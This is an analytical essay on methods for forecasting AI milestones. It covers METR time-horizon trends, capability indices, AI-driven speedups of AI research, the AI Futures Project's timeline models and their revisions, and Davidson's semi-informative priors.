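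*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time from automatically scored tasks may therefore be much too optimistic for a milestone that includes choosing which research to do.

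### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and, by Epoch AI's estimates, has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. It is hard to know what score a milestone requires, though, because an index point, unlike an hour of work, has no natural meaning.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting between the two measures. Among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The rule comes from comparing METR's horizons with index scores for the same models, so this match doesn't independently confirm METR's figure. The rule is mainly useful for extending the horizon trend to models that METR's tasks can't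 measure, assuming the relationship still holds.

AI companies have their own versions of the index. OpenAI's has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's shows a sharper change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 report in which METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

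Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, so AI as a whole may not be progressing 1.9 times as fast. A company that catches up with the leader must improve faster than the leader for a while, even if the leader's pace is constant. A forecaster who wants to know when anyone will first reach a milestone should measure the best model available at each time, whoever made it.

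The choice of models affects the measured rate even within one company. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph with different selections, such as public models only or the largest model family at each date. The user suspected a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and found that the data also fitted such a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. A jump brings a milestone closer only once, so someone who mistakes part of it for faster ongoing growth will forecast dates that are too early.

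*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A forecaster can still date a milestone without such units, given a threshold on the chosen scale and a pattern regular enough to extend. But the objection does apply to forecasters who assume that progress on one scale will follow a straight line without checking whether it has done so in the past.

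### Algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters who count steps in effective compute need to know how quickly algorithms are improving, and estimates differ widely. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a threefold gain per year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. Lifland estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling fiftyfold a year, while Schwarz's estimate was closer to tenfold. At those rates, the amount of AI use a dollar buys at that level doubles every 2.1 months or every 3.6 months, respectively.

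The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure is meant to include only improvements in algorithms. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete, so a forecaster who multiplies a price trend by a hardware trend counts the hardware improvement twice. A company can also lower the price of an older model's level of performance without improving the efficiency of training its best new model by the same factor.

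The choice of estimate affects forecast dates less than a reader might expect from these numbers. Suppose a milestone requires a thousand times more effective compute, and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. If algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the wait is 2.6 years. If they add a tenfold gain, it grows 50-fold a year and the wait is 1.8 years.

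### Success on real work

The most direct evidence about AI research would come from real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete such tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

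Fitting METR's type of curve to these percentages gives a rough doubling time. If the two groups are treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 in October, doubling every five months. That is slightly slower than METR's recent trend, and the horizons are far shorter. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it every 19 months. The two rates differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. The 80% figures are only a rough indication, because there are just two groups of tasks and neither is short.

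Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more of the company's data. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising it to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Horizons predicted from the index are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. These findings are good evidence against using that trend to forecast when reliable, unsupervised research will arrive. They are weaker evidence against using it for milestones that allow people to check the work and try again, for which the 50% horizon may matter more.

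Success rates from real use are harder to compare over time than those from a fixed test, because the tasks can change. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers began assigning harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

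## Allowing for a rate of growth that changes

The dates calculated so far assume that a recent doubling time will hold until the milestone, but it may not. Later doublings could be easier or harder than earlier ones, AI could speed up the research that improves it, and the supply of money, chips and researchers behind the trend could grow more slowly. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have modelled all of these effects. Since April 2025 they have moved their dates by years, first later and then earlier, partly because they kept changing how they modelled these effects.

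### Doublings that get easier or harder

Growth is *superexponential* when each doubling takes less time than the one before and *subexponential* when each takes more. In Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon model, Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, 45% to a constant doubling time and 10% to subexponential growth, while Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. The model makes each doubling take 10% less time than the last if growth is superexponential and 10% more if it is subexponential.

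If the first doubling takes D months, the second takes 0.9D and the third 0.81D. Adding up n of them gives

T = 10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10D. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon passes every finite length within 45 months. The model uses the curve only until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, so it never uses an infinite horizon.

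The table gives the months needed to reach three thresholds from a horizon of 15 minutes.

| Threshold | Doublings | Each takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% interval) | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

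Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds are reached 28 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months apart on the superexponential curve. On that curve, raising the threshold from ten years to 1,200 adds just four more months, so the forecast date depends little on which threshold is chosen.

Critics noticed that the starting horizon hardly matters either. Starting from 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings, but lengthens the wait for a ten-year horizon only from 37 months to 45. Lifland argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the arguments for such growth are stronger for long tasks. That is reasonable, but it means the forecast depends heavily on how good those arguments are.

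The main argument for expecting doublings to get faster is that long tasks differ less from each other than short ones do. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one working month to two takes 63% as long as going from one working day to two. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that the argument applies to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Critics add that there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones, which could make the later doublings harder for a system that learns from examples.

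Lifland and Jurkovic also pointed out that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25 but every seven months over the whole period from 2019. A one-off improvement could produce the same pattern, for instance if companies had just begun training models to act as agents and were making the easy gains first.

Lifland and Jurkovic also made an argument from release delays, which they marked as mistaken in December 2025. Companies used to hold finished models back for longer, reportedly seven months for GPT-4 compared with one month for Grok 3, and they argued that this meant the true trend was bending upwards even more. But if companies finished the early models long before releasing them, the improvement since then took longer than the time between release dates, so the true trend would bend upwards less.

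We can't tell from the past data which curve is right. One critic fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's horizons and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Even among curves of the first type, the date depends on the 10% reduction per doubling, a guess that the original model used as a fixed value. For Lifland's threshold, a reduction of 5% gives 51 months and one of 15% gives 28. An illustrative graph published with *AI 2027* used 15%, although the model used 10%.

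In May 2025 Lifland made the reduction uncertain and changed when it begins. In the revised time-horizon model, growth is superexponential from the start in only a quarter of simulations, and the chance that it is superexponential rises as the horizon lengthens. If doubling times begin to shorten only when the horizon reaches one working week, reaching a ten-year horizon takes about 60 months, compared with 37 if they shorten from the start and 73 if they never do.

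### AI that speeds up AI research

In these models the horizon grows superexponentially even when the doublings are equally hard, because Lifland and Jurkovic also assume that AI will help with AI research. Their gap model measures the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and Lifland's median estimates add up to 42.5 of these months. To convert them to calendar months, a forecaster needs to know how much faster progress will be at each point than it was in 2024.

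Lifland and Jurkovic use a *progress multiplier* to describe how much AI speeds up work on algorithms. A multiplier of 2 means that algorithms improve twice as fast as they would with human researchers alone. In their worked example, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, Lifland's median estimate of its value when a superhuman coder arrives. They assume that algorithms and growing computation each supplied half of AI progress in 2024, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms. With a multiplier of m, the field therefore moves at (1 + m)/2 times its 2024 pace.

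The extra speed, m − 1, has to rise from 0.1 to 7.5, which is a factor of 75. They meant it to grow exponentially with the share of the gap that AI has crossed. If that share is x,

m = 1 + 0.1 × 75^x

The published code left out the subtraction and used 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x instead. The two formulas give the same values at the start and end but differ in between.

| Share of the gap crossed | Intended multiplier | Overall pace | Multiplier in the code | Overall pace |
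|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.83 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 1.43 | 3.06 | 2.03 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 2.27 | 5.10 | 3.05 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 4.75 | 8.5 | 4.75 |

The time needed for each small piece of the gap is the time it would take at the 2024 rate, divided by the pace at that point relative to 2024. The whole gap would take 42.5 months at the 2024 rate. With the intended formula, the total falls to about 28 months, with 18 for the first half of the gap and between nine and ten for the second. With the formula in the code, the total is about 22 months.

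Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and said it changed their median by about nine months. That is more than the difference of five or six months here, probably because the full simulation includes many gaps much longer than 42.5 months, and a similar percentage error in a longer gap amounts to more months.

One critic found another sign of an error by extending the code's formula into the past. It gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI assistance was slowing research down. The intended formula can't give a multiplier below 1, so correcting the code fixes this problem too.

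With these multipliers, the conversion shortens any total by 35%, so FutureSearch's 74.6 months become about 49. If one estimate of the gap is twice another, it is still twice as long after the conversion. In the growing-rate formula, by contrast, each doubling of a long distance adds only about one doubling time, because the pace rises with calendar time. The conversion instead ties the pace to the share of the gap crossed, so a longer gap also delays the speedup.

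A larger problem was that the original model ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. Lifland's May 2025 revision assumes instead that each doubling of all the research ever done brings the same amount of progress.

Suppose research effort has been doubling every two years for a long time, and AI then suddenly makes all of it twice as productive. At first, progress is twice as fast as before. Two years later it's only 33% faster, and after four years only 14% faster, because the stock of past research has grown and is harder to double. To keep progress at twice its old pace, the productivity boost from AI has to keep increasing.

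Lifland credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the May revisions. The table shows how many months each one added to his median date for a superhuman coder.

| Revision | Time-horizon model | Gap model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Chance of superexponential growth rises with the horizon | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to software | +3 | +2 |
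| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computation | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
| Change in the median | +18 | +15 |

The rows don't add up exactly, partly because each effect comes from a separate set of random simulations. Together, the effects moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the gap model's from December 2028 to March 2030. The correction for diminishing returns made the biggest difference in both models.

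### Slower growth in money, chips and researchers

Inputs can keep growing at their recent pace only while investors keep funding them and factories can meet demand. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that computation would grow half as fast from 2029, because investment would be hard to increase further if it hadn't yet produced a superhuman coder. They also expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028, and modeled this by halving the human contribution to progress.

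How much this matters depends on how people and AI work together. If AI multiplies what people do, halving the human contribution halves the pace. If AI's work adds to theirs, only the human part shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of the two resulting paces. For example, if people and AI together move at twice the 2024 pace, halving the human contribution reduces that to 1 times the 2024 pace under the first assumption and 1.5 times under the second, for a mean of about 1.22.

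A slowdown in 2029 does not affect a milestone that arrives in 2028, so it delays only the later dates in a forecast. On METR's trends, a 50% horizon of one working year arrives in September 2028 at 131 days per doubling and in January 2030 at 196.5 days. If progress slows to half its pace from January 2029, the earlier date does not change and the later one moves to January 2031. If only computation slows by half, and it accounts for half of progress, the later date moves to May 2030.

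The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said in an online reply that it may become less certain of the milestone's date if the milestone is further away than expected, partly because computation and staff will be growing more slowly by then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of its members still expected both to slow down.

### A model built on effective compute

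The group combined all three adjustments in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025). One of its main milestones is an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because an automated coder doesn't have to be 30 times as fast.

The model measures the distance in effective compute. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to have the time horizon of an automated coder, then projects how fast companies will reach that amount. Effective compute grows partly through larger training runs and partly through research that makes the software more efficient. The speed of that research depends on coding labour, computation for experiments, and *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. As effective compute grows, AI does more of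 the coding and its taste improves, which speeds up the research.

Expressing everything in effective compute makes it easier to see what each assumption changes. If long tasks are easier than expected, each doubling of the horizon needs less effective compute. AI assistance makes software improve faster, while a shortage of chips slows the growth of training runs. A forecaster who instead shortened the doubling time separately for each reason could easily count the same effect twice.

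With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two years of the difference came from expecting less help from AI before full coding automation, both because of diminishing returns and because the old model had overestimated the intermediate speed-ups. The coding error caused half of that overestimate, and an optimistic choice of curve caused the rest. New estimates, mostly of the horizon trend, added about a year. Slower growth in computation and staff, and accounting for research's need for computation for experiments as well as people, each added about another year.

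These corrections changed the group's views more than the new evidence from 2025 did. This is a reason to be wary of complicated models, since readers of the April version couldn't have guessed from its stated uncertainty about each gap that it was missing an input. But outsiders found several of the problems, which is a reason to publish such models.

The shape of the horizon curve still had a large effect. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecast an automated coder in 2029. Changing only the curve, from superexponential to exponential, moved the forecast to 2034. An exponential curve with the shorter doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

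The model also continues past coding to a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researchers' taste and can do the whole job of AI research. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last, as doublings do on the superexponential horizon curve. If each doubling takes longer, the field needs more computation to keep accelerating.

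In the older *AI 2027* takeoff model, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings would take 3.2 times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so ten would take 26 times as long as the first. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The evidence for these ratios is weak, and Kokotajlo trusted the model less for this stage than for the dates before it.

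### Extrapolating the speed-up itself

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Lowering the horizon removes about 1.6 doublings, or about seven months if each takes 4.5 months.

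Changing the guess about the required horizon therefore still moved the date by more than half a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this a huge weakness of the method and doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

Their simplest version has three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1. If uplift is U₀ today and U₁ when an automated coder arrives, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the time left is

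T = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The final uplift hardly affects this, since using the full model's median-case value of 32 would add less than four months. The current uplift matters far more, and it is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought these numbers too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

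| Uplift today | Doublings left to an uplift of 20 | Months, doubling every 3.5 months | Months, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 9 | 13 |

Subtracting 1 from each uplift shows the difference between the first two rows. An uplift of 1.2 represents five times as much help as one of 1.04 (0.2 compared with 0.04), or more than two doublings, even though the uplifts themselves look similar.

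The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose average estimate of the speed multiplier rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, those answers mean the extra speed doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

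Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct, because the factor cancels out. The estimate would be too short if they exaggerated more as the models improved, which seems quite possible.

The August update also used revenue. An earlier, cruder version of this method took AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and extended it to $100 trillion. This 5,000-fold increase would take six years, until late 2031. The new version links the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a slowdown in data centres or a speed-up in research also changes the revenue forecast. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 index points. The group expected revenue growth to slow, so it assumed that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold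 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

Revenue is hard to use for forecasting this milestone because nobody knows how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company uses for customers rather than research. Uplift is a better measure because it is closer to what the milestone means, although revenue is much easier to observe.

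Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and revenue, which he found striking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three and all three depend on the same forecasts of computation and research. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

They also corrected a double count. The model had treated recent progress as the work of people alone, although AI was already contributing to it. This made each horizon doubling appear to need less effective compute than it did. Adding AI's help to the forecast then counted that help twice, so the forecast date for the milestone was too early. Anyone who adds an AI speed-up to a recent trend needs to check how much of that speed-up the trend already includes.

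### How much AI was accelerating progress by late 2026

Direct evidence about the feedback began to appear that autumn. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a technical report published with the model), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing staff.

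Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

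Other choices of data give different answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main analysis gave a 1.9-fold estimate for benchmark scores. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't determine which estimate is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

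The faster progress did not yet amount to AI improving itself. Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He noted METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

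Self-reported gains were much larger. The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive. If that were today's uplift, the three-parameter formula would give only four months until an automated coder. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

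In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even its most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

In the simplified gap model, progress reaches 1.7 times its 2024 pace only after AI has crossed 61% of the gap, and the rest takes about six more months. If progress is really at 1.3 times that pace, AI has crossed 42% of the gap, and about 12 months remain. So when forecasters infer their position from the current speed, a modest error in measuring that speed can double the forecast wait. Neither wait gives a good estimate of the date, since both assume that Lifland's 2025 guesses about the gap and the final multiplier were right.

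Lifland and colleagues did something similar with the full model, keeping only the simulations in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May gave later dates, because fewer of the remaining runs had such fast growth. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

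Selecting simulations that fit new evidence is sound if the model is roughly right. But when a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, its structure may be wrong, and the surviving simulations could match the present for the wrong reasons. The group looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusion. It had also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main result.

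Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition is demanding because, with diminishing returns, progress would drift back towards its old pace if AI's help stopped growing. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

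Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff. The cause matters for forecasting because acceleration from AI assistance could continue as the models improve, while acceleration from spending will fade when budgets stop growing so fast.

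## Giving a range instead of a date

A single date doesn't show how far the forecast would move if the count or the rate were slightly different. It also leaves out luck, which affects when research results arrive. A forecaster can allow for both by estimating a range of distances and then converting that range into years.

### Five steps that arrive at random

Suppose a milestone needs five discoveries, one after another, and researchers currently make one every five years on average. Suppose also that each discovery arrives at random, so the chance of making the next one within a year is about 18%, however long people have been looking for it. If the pace never changes, the total wait follows a gamma distribution with a median of 23 years. There is a 10% chance of finishing within about 12 years and a 10% chance of needing more than 40.

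Now suppose the pace doubles every five years. The three figures are distances at today's rate, so the forecaster can convert each one to a date with the growing-rate formula. A longer distance always gives a later date, so the 10th percentile distance gives the 10th percentile date. The range of 12 to 40 years shrinks to 7 to 14 years, with a median of 10.

| Luck with the discoveries | Years if the pace is constant | Pace doubles every 15 years | Every 5 years | Every 3 years |
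|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (10th percentile) | 12 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Median | 23 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Bad (90th percentile) | 40 | 22.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |

At a constant pace, bad luck delays the milestone by 28 years compared with good luck. If the pace doubles every five years, the delay is about six years. Acceleration also shrinks the effect of a miscount. If the milestone needs ten discoveries instead of five, the median wait rises from 23 years to 48 at a constant pace, but only from 10 to 15 with the five-year doubling.

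The growth rate then matters much more. With median luck, the wait is 8 years if the pace doubles every 3 years and 16 years if it doubles every 15. The difference between good and bad luck produces the same twofold spread when the doubling time is 5 years. A forecaster who expects acceleration should therefore put more work into dating past steps than into perfecting the list of future ones.

Few forecasters know the growth rate well enough to pick one column. Weighting the three doubling times equally gives a range of about 7 to 19 years, with a median of 10. Most of the extra width is at the late end, because the work is likely to take more than 14 years only in the slow-growth case.

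Today's rate is uncertain too. If the estimate of one discovery every five years is based on only four discoveries in 20 years, the range assuming a constant pace widens from 12–40 years to about 11–63 years.

### Repeated trials with an unknown chance of success

The five-discovery forecaster claims to know how many steps are left. Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI without that knowledge in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the Open Philanthropy report that treated AI research as a series of failed attempts at AGI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since heard only how much research and computation went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

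One answer comes from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and all n trials so far have failed, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for 2021 and 20% by the end of 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

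Davidson's remedy is to replace the 2 with a larger number, m. The chance of success on the very first trial is then 1/m, and after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k / (n + m − 1 + k)

To choose m, he looked at other technologies. Ambitious research programmes sometimes reach their goals within 50 years, which suggested an m of no more than 1,000. Technologies that transform work and society, as farming and industry did, are very rare, which suggested an m of at least 100. He settled on about 300. After 64 failed trials, the formula gives a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, of success in the next 16.

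He then redefined a trial, in one version as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and in another as a 1% rise in the computation used to develop the largest AI system to date. He chose percentage rises because his uncertainty about how much effort AGI would take spanned several orders of magnitude. Like a doubling, a 1% rise multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, and about 70 such rises make one doubling.

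He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same answer as before. AI research seemed to be growing at 11% a year, so it was getting through trials 2.6 times as fast. Measured in the old calendar-year trials, that is about 164 past failures and 41 future trials, which gives a probability of 41/(164 + 299 + 41), or 8%. The probability less than doubles because the extra past failures partly offset the extra future trials.

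Davidson expected computation to grow even faster, and counting by it gave 15%. He also gave half the weight to versions that ignore failures from before anyone could afford roughly as much computation as a human brain performs. The two other ways of counting gave probabilities two to four times as high as counting by calendar years. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, and included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible.

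These percentages date from early 2021, and since then the trials have come faster than Davidson assumed. His cautious projection had the largest training run costing $100 million by 2036, with computation 100 times cheaper. Such a run would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3's training did. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, that increase would take less than five years. Even the increase in his aggressive projection, with a $100 billion training run, would take only nine.

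#### Several achievements instead of one

AGI may require several separate achievements, such as good memory, planning and learning from few examples. Davidson modelled this by giving each achievement its own unknown chance of success and requiring all of them. To isolate the effect of requiring more achievements, he held the probability of AGI within the first 100 years of research fixed. In his preferred calendar-year version, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. Needing many achievements makes success in the early decades unlikely, so more of the fixed probability falls in later decades. The results were similar when the achievements had to come one after another.

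Requiring more achievements does not push AGI further away in the model, because the model assumes only that at least one achievement is missing. In the five-discovery example, the chance of finishing within 16 years at a constant pace is 22% with five discoveries left and 96% with one left. Anyone with good reason to think that several hard steps remain should therefore use lower probabilities than Davidson's, as he accepts.

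The model also assumes that the achievements are independent, which he calls "fairly unrealistic". If researchers solved the first three easily, that should make them more optimistic about the fourth, but in this model it doesn't change its forecast.

#### Objections to the framework

The most obvious objection is that research isn't a series of identical trials. Davidson answers in his shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that the inputs affect the results much more than the mathematical form does. For example, once research had gone on for a few decades, his sequential model and the simple one gave chances of success in any given year that were within a factor of two of each other. He admits that he tried only a few alternatives.

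Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, lists as another weakness that small changes in the definition of AGI hardly affect the answer. This is a serious drawback when comparing milestones, because an AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks might arrive years before one that can do all of them.

A reader of the guide's LessWrong edition called the framework useless, arguing that a "first trial" isn't a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. This is partly a problem of wording. In Davidson's usual version, a first-trial chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within 299 trials, and people can judge that without picturing a first trial in 1957. But nobody has good evidence that the right number is 299 rather than 99 or 999. Using 99 would raise the forecast for 2036 from 4% to 9%, and using 999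 would lower it to 1.5%.

I think the evidence the framework leaves out is a bigger problem than any of these. By the end of 2025, the calendar-year version had five more failures, and its probability of AGI by 2036 had fallen from 4.2% to 2.9%. Over those five years, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that could complete programming tasks lasting hours. Davidson deliberately excluded such evidence to give people a starting point they could adjust, but for a forecaster in 2026, the adjustment matters far more than the starting point.

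### How quickly the error band widens

When a technology has a measured trend, past forecasting errors show how wide the range should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they forecast costs from a past year using only the data available up to then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

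Their model is a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year moves the whole future path, and the next forecast starts from the new level instead of returning to an old trend line. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead grows in proportion to

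τ + τ² / m

The first term arises because new shocks accumulate. The second arises because the drift is estimated from a limited record, and a small error in the yearly rate adds to the forecast error every year. The table shows the square root, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
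| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The second term is larger than the first once τ is greater than m, meaning that the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back. Beyond that point, the main source of error is the estimated rate. At the start of 2026, METR's trend since 2023 covered about three years, so by this reasoning errors in the doubling time would dominate forecasts for 2029 and later. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of costs, not AI capabilities, so the size of their errors may not apply to AI, but any rate estimated from a short record has this problem.

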